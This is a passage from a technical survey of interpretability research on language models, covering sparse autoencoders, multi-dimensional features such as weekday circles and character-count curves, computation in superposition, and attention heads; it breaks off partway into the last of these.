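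This test is harsh because, by Donoho and Tanner's approximate formula, basis pursuit would need about 129 dimensions to recover most such codes even if given the true directions. Still, TopK's success in the equal-frequency case shows that the directions could be learned. High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

For real activations, where the right answer is unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values and another did the same with its encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, could move each decoder direction only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, this third version nearly matched ordinary SAEs:

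| Test | Soft-frozen SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| accuracy of written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| reading a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than the word "random" suggests, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did worse on some tests: they explained only about 0.6 of the variance, and the one with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. But on reading a concept from one latent, the frozen-decoder version scored 0.70, matching the ordinary SAE at one sparsity level. With tens of thousands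 of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and the results do not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing real.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that unstable SAEs are compatible with a fixed set of true features, which they call *atomic*. They assume that a model's activations are exactly h = Az, where z holds the strengths of m features, at most k of them active and none negative. They also assume that A never shrinks a 2k-sparse vector by more than a constant factor, and that the inputs cover every set of k features with enough variety in their strengths.

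Their first theorem extends the classical ones to dictionaries of other sizes. Any dictionary that also reproduces every activation, has the same kind of geometry and never uses more than k active features must be at least as large as the true one. If it has the same size, it is the true one. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2k active features. They illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so the invented vocabulary saves nothing.

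The second theorem, the *recovery principle*, concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the n most frequent. If a dictionary with n latents has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(n)

for some constant C that does not depend on n or m. The result requires that the SAE use the right number of active latents and that no feature always accompanies another. Larger SAEs should then recover more and more of the list of features, starting with the most frequent.

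The guarantee is weak. If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to n^(1−1/α). At α = 2 that is √n, or 64 features for 4,096 latents if the constant of proportionality is 1. As α approaches 1, the guaranteed number stops growing with n. SAEs recovered far more features in simulations, so the theorem predicts the pattern of recovery but not how many features are recovered.

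A third theorem, which covers hierarchies, appears to contradict Dorrell's result. Under this theorem, a large enough dictionary recovers both the broad feature and the narrow ones, in the sense that it has latents that activate on nearly the right inputs. The results differ because they assume different training objectives. An L1 penalty always penalizes activating "dog" and "labrador" together, whereas a TopK SAE can activate both without an extra penalty if k is large enough. The theorem also assumes that the strengths of the two features vary separately, so that one combined direction cannot fit both, whereas in the labrador example above they had a fixed ratio.

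Peng and colleagues therefore expect splitting to disappear once an SAE has enough latents. With one latent for a family of features, an SAE learns mainly the broad direction. With slightly more latents, it learns mixtures such as "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent covers the whole family. With enough, it learns each feature separately.

They tested these predictions on TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, 73 per cent of the directions in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, and the figure for Nemotron was 69 per cent. Matching latents by the correlation between their activations instead gave 60 per cent for Gemini and 66 per cent for Nemotron. Between SAEs trained on different data sets, 26 to 59 per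 cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent, and usually close to zero, for principal components.

The temporary splitting also appeared. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent activated on 96 per cent of words starting with "ab" and 88 per cent of those starting with "ap", as a latent for the letter A should. The best match covered only 24 and 34 per cent with 2,048 latents, but 95 and 93 per cent with 131,072. This dip in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest, so too small a k seems to have caused it.

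These results show that much of what SAEs learn does not depend on their exact size or training data, but not that the models are built from atomic features. Regularities in the texts themselves could produce recurring directions, and principal components are a weak comparison because they aren't chosen to be sparse. Soft-frozen SAEs would be a harder test. Embedding models also differ from the language models whose residual streams most SAE research studies.

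The results are also consistent with those of Paulo and Belrose, who held size and data fixed and varied the seed. Peng and colleagues asked how much of a small dictionary reappears in larger ones, and they matched latents by decoder direction or by activation, without requiring the encoder weights to agree too. The recovery principle applies to any dictionary with a low enough loss, whatever its seed. The number of features it guarantees grows with n, but their fraction of the latents falls as n^(−1/α). Two very wide SAEs could therefore share more features than two narrow ones and still differ in most of their latents.

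## What if a feature is not a single independent direction?

Dictionary learning gives each feature one direction and usually expects unrelated features to be nearly orthogonal, but both assumptions can fail. Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product, and a model's predictions don't determine which inner product to use. Some quantities, such as the day of the week or the length of a line of text, take up several dimensions. Splitting such a quantity into many separate latents can hide the shape that the latents form together.

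### Choosing an inner product

The last layer of a language model scores each token y by the inner product ⟨λ, γ_y⟩, where λ is the final activation vector and γ_y is a trained vector for the token, called its *unembedding*. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores.

As with word embeddings, we can therefore change the coordinates without changing the model's outputs. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces γ_y with A(γ_y − γ₀) and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and γ₀ is any fixed vector. This lowers every score by the same amount, ⟨λ, γ₀⟩, but generally changes the angles between vectors.

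Suppose four tokens have two-dimensional unembeddings. Let γ₀ = (1, 0.5), and let A be the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (0, 2). The activation λ = (1, 2) then becomes A⁻ᵀλ = (0.5, 1.5).

| Token | Old vector | Old score | New vector | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 3 | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 4 | (1, 1) | 2 |

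In the old coordinates, changing the gender adds (1, 0) and changing the language adds (1, 1), so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. In the new coordinates they are 90 degrees apart, but the model makes exactly the same predictions. Coherence and restricted isometry constants therefore depend on the coordinates, while rank and linear independence do not. The choice of coordinates is more constrained in the residual stream, because most transformers divide the stream by its ordinary length before each layer, and few coordinate changes other than rotations preserve that length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

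Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed the *causal inner product* to settle the choice. It is meant to make two concepts orthogonal if they can vary separately, as gender and language can. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The causal inner product of u and v is uᵀΣ⁻¹v, which equals the ordinary inner product of Au and Av for any matrix A with AᵀA = Σ⁻¹. The matrix in the example satisfies this equation.

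This inner product also lets us use the same direction to probe for a concept and to steer it. The direction (1, 0) is a probe for gender, since its inner product with λ is the score for "queen" minus the score for "king". But adding (1, 0) to λ would also raise the score of "roi" relative to "king". To change the gender alone, the steering vector has to be a multiple of (1, −1), which is at right angles to the language direction (1, 1). In the new coordinates, the probe becomes (2, 0) and the steering vector becomes (0.5, 0), so they point in the same direction.

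The guarantee holds only if separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Without "reine", the same formula would put gender and language 60 degrees apart. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that the method needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept, and many concepts have no such pairs. It is weak evidence for this inner product that unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

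### The circle of weekdays

Changing the inner product cannot make a two-dimensional feature one-dimensional. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) allow a feature's value to be a short list of numbers. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts that are statistically independent or are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and different dog breeds are mutually exclusive. A point that varies around a circle cannot be split this way, because whichever axes we choose, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

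To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 by cosine similarity and scored 1,000 groups by how irreducible they were. In three of the groups, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

They then tested whether models use such circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day, so the plane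 carries enough information to determine the day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition instead.

A plane that represents the seven days of the week does not necessarily represent the times between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that they were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly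 small shifts.

Interventions gave stronger evidence against continuity. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction outside the plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they steered around the circle at layer 2, the model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than along its edge, so it didn't fill the gaps between days either.

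Steering at layer 28 produced smooth changes in the output, as earlier work found. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the layer's closeness to the output, where blending two vectors largely blends two sets of scores. Their results support the view that the model represents weekdays as seven discrete states arranged in a circle. But weekdays are discrete in language too, so they are a poor guide to how models represent quantities that vary by degrees.

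### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in the current line. The model needs this count to break lines correctly in fixed-width text, although it receives only tokens. A linear probe after the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. A curve that advances steadily in one direction would give the same result, so the probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

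The average layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve. Six principal components account for 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. Mathematicians call a curve or smooth surface a *manifold*. This one has one intrinsic dimension but takes up about six dimensions of the activation space. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps, and giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish.

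Packing a curve into few dimensions causes interference between distant points. Suppose that each angle s on a closed curve has the five-dimensional unit vector

(1, √2 cos s, √2 sin s, √2 cos 2s, √2 sin 2s)/√5

Two points an angle t apart then have an inner product of (1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t)/5. This is 1 at t = 0, falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call *ringing*, among Haiku's average activations, the probes for each count and the decoder directions.

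Two experiments tested the curve's role. In the first, removing its subspace from an early layer had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. The second used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, and replaced the average activation for the true count with that for other counts, within the six-dimensional subspace only. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. The extra dimensions also help with the calculation. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The inner product of the count and width vectors is then large just before the line is full. If each number occupied one dimension, a linear map could only rescale it, and the product of the two would have no such peak.

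It is less clear how much the exact shape matters. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model fine-tuned to arrange its counts along an idealised helix had a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, while one fine-tuned on the task itself had an error of 4.6. The second model was more accurate even though it matched the helix less closely, with an R² of 0.19 against 0.34 over counts from 20 to 300.

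### How a sparse dictionary divides a curve

A dictionary can represent a curve with a few latents that together span its subspace, or it can *tile* the curve with many latents, each active along a short stretch. Tiling has a lower L1 penalty. On a circle of radius 1, the penalty is largest halfway between neighboring latents, where the coefficients add up to 1/cos(δ/2) for latents separated by an angle δ. This sum is 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents and 1.05 with ten. Adding more latents lowers it further, so the L1 objective favors tiling just as it favors feature splitting.

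In a dictionary of 10 million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that covered successive ranges of Haiku's character count, with about two active at a time. Interpolating between neighbouring features closely reproduced the 150 averages, apart from slight kinks near the feature directions. The ten features and the curve therefore both describe the same object.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found less orderly tilings. For each concept, they picked the best latents one at a time and measured how much of the curve's variance the selection explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the curve occupied. They call this *dilution*, meaning that many overlapping latents share the curve and no small group accounts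 for it. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, and so activated once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

SAEs trained with different seeds share few latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest tiling as one reason, since two dictionaries can tile the same curve with their tiles in different places. Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible subspaces, which is consistent with tiling a curve but equally consistent with flat subspaces.

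Tiling also makes the curve hard to recover from the latents. Latents for neighbouring stretches may point in quite different directions, so grouping them by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss them. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by which ones activate together or exclude one another, and this recovered the correct groups more clearly for colours, weekdays and temperatures.

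### Hierarchies of concepts

Features in a hierarchy are dependent because one implies another. Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch found that, under the causal inner product, the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" tends to be orthogonal to the change that narrows it to "mammal". They measured these angles in Gemma and Llama 3, using words from the WordNet database. The earlier example has this form, with "labrador" adding (0, 1) to "dog" at (1, 0).

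This orthogonality can arise without a meaningful hierarchy. Suppose N words have orthogonal vectors of length 1. The average of all N vectors has an inner product of 1/N with itself and with the average of any subset. The difference between the two averages is therefore orthogonal to the overall average, even if we choose the subset at random. This makes random nested groups an important comparison for Park and colleagues' result, but it doesn't refute that result, because they use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average.

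In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a condition they call *conditional orthogonality*, under which every pair of concepts at different levels is orthogonal, not only parents and their own children, and concepts at the same level may overlap. They built MP-SAE, an SAE with a matching pursuit encoder, for this condition. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0), "cat" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 1, 0). A probe along "cat" reads 0.6, although no cat is present. Matching pursuit selects "animal" and subtracts it, then does the same with "dog", which leaves nothing to assign to "cat".

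On artificial trees of concepts, only MP-SAE preserved both the overlaps within levels and the orthogonality between levels. This shows that the encoder suits data with that structure, but doesn't show that language models have it. The experiments on trained networks used image and vision-language models.

### The geometry built into each encoder

MP-SAE is one example of an SAE whose design favours concepts with a particular geometry. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is true of every SAE, because the encoder limits the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts produce activations near 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, any ReLU latent that responds to the middle one must also respond to at least one of the others. In a TopK SAE without biases, doubling an activation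 vector leaves the same latents on top, so which latents are active depends on the vector's direction and not its length.

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU (a ReLU with a threshold) | one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| TopK | a set of pyramid-shaped regions | those at different angles that need equally many latents |
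| SpaDE | near a stored point | those separated by distance |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, which compares an activation with stored points and activates the latents for the nearest ones. They compared it with other SAE designs on two-dimensional clusters, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on clusters that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most about 0.5 on clusters that it could not. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both kinds. In another test, the clusters occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only if k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

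These artificial clusters suit SpaDE, which may also split one concept into several. But the argument from the shape of the active regions doesn't depend on the clusters. An SAE may find no latent for a concept because of its encoder's geometry, even if the network represents the concept.

### Exceptions, or a different unit of analysis?

Engels and colleagues treat the circles as a refinement of the linear picture. They write an activation as

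h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix with a few columns. Counting each column as a direction gives h = Az again, so circles and curves don't contradict the equation. They do undermine the assumption that each entry of z has a meaning of its own and can vary independently of the others.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude from this that manifolds should replace directions as the basic unit of interpretability. They still model an activation as a sum, but each term is a point on a curve or surface. Changing a single latent can push an activation off the curve, which they suggest is why steering with single latents often fails. Gurnee and colleagues prefer to use both curves and sparse features. The curve made the comparison of two counts much easier to understand, but they could study it directly only because they already knew which variable to look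 for. The sparse features gave them a starting point that didn't require that knowledge.

The character count is the strongest argument for treating a curve as a unit, because Haiku's attention heads use the curve's shape in a calculation. The weekday experiments justify treating the weekdays as a two-dimensional feature, but not as a continuous one. The circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' work came from patterns of word co-occurrence, so an orderly shape alone is not evidence that a network computes with it.

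There is limited evidence on how common such features are. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models, but they mainly examined concepts chosen because their values vary along a range or cycle, such as age, temperature and colour, in prompts where little else changed. Smooth curves are likely in those conditions. They also steered between the average activations for different values and saw the output change smoothly, but Gupta and colleagues' results show that this smoothness can depend on the layer. A search without concepts specified in advance is more informative. It recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new manifold for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

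Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them. None of these studies estimates what fraction of a model's features, or of the variance in its activations, belongs to curves or surfaces. They also do not establish how often a fitted curve has meaningful points between the observed ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour next, because it varies continuously.

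## How much can a layer compute on features that share dimensions?

A layer stores a feature by keeping its value available to later layers, and computes a feature by creating a value that no linear probe could read before. For example, it might combine separate features for French and for dogs into "the text is in French and mentions a dog". A weighted sum of the two features plus a constant can't produce this value, because if it is 0 when neither feature is active and 0 when either is active alone, it is also 0 when both are active. The layer therefore needs non-linear neurons. If it computes more new features than it has neurons, the features must share neurons, which is called *computation in superposition*.

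"Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage and colleagues, includes small networks trained to return the absolute value of each of many inputs between −1 and 1. Each network has a layer of ReLU neurons followed by an output ReLU. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons. After training on dense inputs, the most important features had their own neurons, but when inputs were sparse, several features shared each neuron.

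Two features can share a neuron if a second neuron corrects the larger interference between them. For example, a neuron can have input weights of 2 for feature a and 1/2 for feature b, and output weights of 1/2 and 2. Either feature alone then produces its own correct output, but it also affects the other's. Feature b adds a quarter of its value to a's output, while a adds four times its value to b's. A second neuron, which responds to a and has a large negative output weight for b, pushes b's output below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. The network then makes a large error only when both features are active.

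### Every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a task they call the *universal AND* to find out how many functions a layer can compute this way. The inputs are m features with values 0 or 1, of which at most k are active. For each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs, a linear probe on the neurons must return 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, with error below ε.

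They require small errors because further computation needs more than a threshold that separates active from inactive cases. If inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, the next layer may be unable to compute the AND of two such features, however many neurons it has.

The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of binary inputs uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is the AND of x₁ and x₂. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Each neuron then outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read off the AND of a pair, a probe averages all neurons connected to both inputs.

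Let q be the probability that a neuron is connected to a given input. If both members of the pair are active, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1. If only one member is active, a neuron has a nonzero output only when it is also connected to another active input, so the average is about (k−1)q instead of 0. If neither is active, the average is smaller still, about k²q²/2. A small q keeps these errors small, but q can't be too small, because each pair's average covers only about dq² neurons.

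With q = (ln m)²/√d, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width proportional to (ln m)⁸/ε² is enough for any fixed k. This width grows more slowly than any power of m, but the eighth power makes the bound useless at practical sizes. The table sets the constant of proportionality and ε to 1. Its last column is a direct calculation for the easiest case, with at most two active inputs, q = 0.24 and errors below 1/2.

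| Inputs m | One neuron per pair | (ln m)⁸ | Direct calculation, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5.2 million | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 52 million | 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 billion | 4,900 |

The formula gives no saving over one neuron per pair until the number of inputs, m, exceeds about 10,000, and it doesn't give fewer neurons than inputs until m is about 2 × 10¹¹. The direct calculation uses the union bound. When two inputs are active, a pair's reading is most likely to fail if one member of the pair is active together with a third input. That reading fails only if at least half of the neurons shared by the pair are also connected to the third input. The probability of this shrinks exponentially with d, while there are only about m³/2 combinations to check. Most of the eighth power therefore comes from the proof, not the construction.

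Having more active inputs is an obstacle, however. Going from 2 active inputs to 50 requires q to be about 50 times smaller. The layer then needs about 2,400 times as many neurons to keep the same number in each pair's average. With 1,000 inputs, that is more neurons than it would take to give each pair its own.

### Inputs that overlap

These widths assume that each input arrives separately. If the inputs are stored along overlapping directions, each neuron reads the features in its subset with some interference. Hänni and colleagues' theorem for this case gives a width of √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, but their abstract gives m^(2/3).

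The larger figure, m^(2/3), follows from a rough count. When k is small, each reading has an error of about 1/√d, and with q near 1/√d, each neuron sums about m/√d readings. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about √(m/d^1.5), which is small only if d exceeds m^(2/3). Since the published argument for √m is only a sketch, m^(2/3) is the safer figure for this construction. For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000.

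### Error correction between layers

In a deep network, interference from one layer enters the next. If each layer tripled the errors in its input, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and the network could no longer distinguish 0 from 1.

Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with one that corrects errors. Ideally, it would apply the function

3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

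to the reading of each feature. This function returns 0 for readings up to 1/3 and 1 for readings of 2/3 or more. But it needs two neurons per feature, more than the layer has, so the construction rounds the inputs of shared neurons instead.

The correcting layer writes each feature, with random signs, to a random subset of about √(d/k) neurons. Without interference, the input to every neuron would be a whole number, usually −1, 0 or 1. A staircase function made of a few ReLUs rounds the actual input to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, which removes any interference below 1/3. Later readings of the features still have errors of about √(k/d), because active features sometimes share a neuron, but these errors no longer grow from layer to layer.

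A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a logical circuit with L layers of m gates, as long as at most k gates in each layer are on. The network needs 2L layers and a width of about m^(2/3)k², again ignoring logarithmic factors, and it is correct on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The method requires features to be 0 or 1, because rounding would erase any information carried by intermediate values.

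Trained models show some signs of similar behaviour. In experiments on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found that changing an activation vector barely affected the output until the change passed a certain size. Hänni and colleagues cite these plateaus as weak evidence for error correction. The abrupt changes between weekdays that Gupta and colleagues found fit the same pattern. Neither result shows that the plateaus exist to remove interference.

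### A limit from counting parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on how the network works. Write m′ for the number of new features. Choose m′ pairs of inputs, and consider all the ways of assigning their ANDs to m′ numbered outputs. Each assignment is a different function, so a network that can compute any of them needs a different setting of its parameters for each. There are m′! assignments and only 2ᴮ settings of B bits, so

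B ≥ log₂(m′!)

which is on the order of m′ log m′. For three ANDs there are six assignments, and two bits are too few to distinguish them. For a million ANDs, the bound is about 18.5 million bits.

A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights. At a fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per weight, d must therefore be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) to compute m′ features. A single layer of 16-bit weights needs about 1,075 neurons to compute any assignment of a million ANDs, and with 4,096 neurons it can compute at most about 12 million. But the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it can compute.

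The bound remains on the order of m′ log m′ even if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, for any constant ε below 1/2. Adler and Shavit show this by choosing a large set of assignments, any two of which differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. If a network is correct on at least a fraction 1−ε of the inputs, its outputs agree with the intended assignment more often than with any other in the set, so they still identify that assignment.

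The argument concerns the range of functions an architecture can be set to compute, so one particular function may have a much shorter description. The argument also relies on the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter and m′ is a constant fraction of all possible pairs, the lower bound falls to about m′ bits, up to a constant factor.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. For features used in few ANDs, the network assigns each AND a random group of neurons and sends both of its inputs there. Features used in many ANDs get a reusable random code, much as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. Averaging and thresholding then restore exact values of 0 and 1, so the network can chain any number of these steps.

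According to their theorems, this takes on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons, a factor of √(log m′) above the lower bound. (Their abstract puts the logarithm inside the square root, which would close the gap.) But the theorems allow only two active inputs. Extending the construction to k active inputs multiplies the width by on the order of k2ᵏ log m. For k = 20, k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million, so we can learn little from the construction about layers with many active features.

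Hänni and colleagues' small widths are compatible with Adler and Shavit's lower bound because the universal AND has a separate probe for every pair of inputs. A million inputs have 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Under the bound, a single square layer of 16-bit weights would need about 1.1 million neurons to compute the ANDs of all these pairs, while the universal AND uses 4,900. Its table of probes has one row per pair, and assigning the ANDs to different outputs only requires reordering the rows. The bits that Adler and Shavit count are therefore in the probes, which don't add to the number of neurons. When a layer must pass on its results in compressed form, as in the deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues need a width of m^(2/3), which is above the lower bound.

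### Do trained networks compute this way?

The constructions show what weights could do, but training might not produce such weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) provides a test case, a small network used to try out a method for splitting weights into mechanisms. The network's task is to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. Fixed random directions map the inputs into a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and the same directions are used to read out the results.

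The network did better than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. But Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution did not depend on sparsity as much as computation in superposition should, so they called the behaviour *compressed computation* instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to the random directions. Because these overlap slightly, the residual stream returns a mixture of the inputs instead of x itself, and the neurons have to correct it. Their actual target is

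ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is the identity minus the Gram matrix of the random directions. Bhagat and colleagues therefore trained the 50 neurons directly on this target and varied M. With uniform inputs between −1 and 1, ignoring one ReLU costs an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active. Ignoring half of them gives a loss of about 0.083 per feature.

On sparse inputs, the network's loss fell below 0.083 only when M was not zero. The advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03, which is also the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions. When training continued on a target without M, the loss immediately returned to 0.083. This is strong evidence that the network was exploiting the linear term, M. The explanation is incomplete, though, because weights designed from M alone achieved a loss below 0.083 but didn't match the trained network.

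The choice of loss may explain why training ignored half of the functions. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half of the features and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.75 on all of them. A mean squared loss favours the first network (0.50 against 0.56), but a mean fourth-power loss favours the second (0.32 against 0.50).

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a version of the same toy model on the fourth power of the error. In their network, each feature activates its own small set of neurons, a sparse binary code, and the output weights are a pseudoinverse of the input weights. When they replaced the trained weights with hand-designed codes of this kind, the loss was only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network. This is good evidence that they understand the mechanism,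 but language models are trained on a different loss, so they may not use it.

Researchers also disagree about which earlier networks count as having learned to compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit Gibson (2026) with the first toy model in which training produced computation in superposition, so they evidently exclude the absolute-value network. Adler and Shavit, however, report that their later work with Dan Alistarh found, in small networks trained in the ordinary way, their method of assigning neurons to each AND. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model of the universal AND with dense circuits, but that model restricts only the number of neurons and doesn't approach the theoretical limits.

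### Features that nothing uses

Probes can find the universal AND even in a network that hasn't learned it. Hänni and colleagues prove that, if the inputs are sparse, a sufficiently wide layer of ReLU neurons with random, normally distributed weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable. For a given pair, the probe adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs.

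Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only the two members of the pair are active. Neurons whose two weights have the same sign have an average output of 0.80, because the weights reinforce each other. When the signs are opposite, the weights partly cancel and the average is 0.33. If only one member is active, both groups of neurons average 0.40 and the probe returns about zero. Rescaling the difference between the two averages gives a reading near 1 when both features are active and near 0 otherwise.

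These ANDs did not come from training, and no later layer uses them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that such ANDs could explain why Marks found that linear probes on language models could read the exclusive or (XOR) of arbitrary pairs of concepts. The XOR of two features is their sum minus twice their AND, so a linear probe can read the XOR whenever it can read both features and their AND. A randomly initialised network is therefore a useful control for probes that look for combinations of features. To show that a model uses a combination, researchers must change the combination's value and measure the effect on the model's behaviour, which is why Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence.

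## What do matrix decompositions show about attention heads?

An *attention head* is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Its only non-linear step is a softmax over tokens, so linear algebra describes a head more completely than it describes a layer of ReLU neurons. Everything a head does depends on two matrices, and decomposing them gives the directions the head reads from and writes to. These directions match the model's features only under certain conditions.

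### The two matrices of a head

Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector of token i. A head has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K and a value matrix W_V, each of which turns xᵢ into a short vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. It also has an output matrix W_O. The head works in three steps:

1. It scores each pair of tokens by the inner product of token i's query and token j's key, which is xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ.
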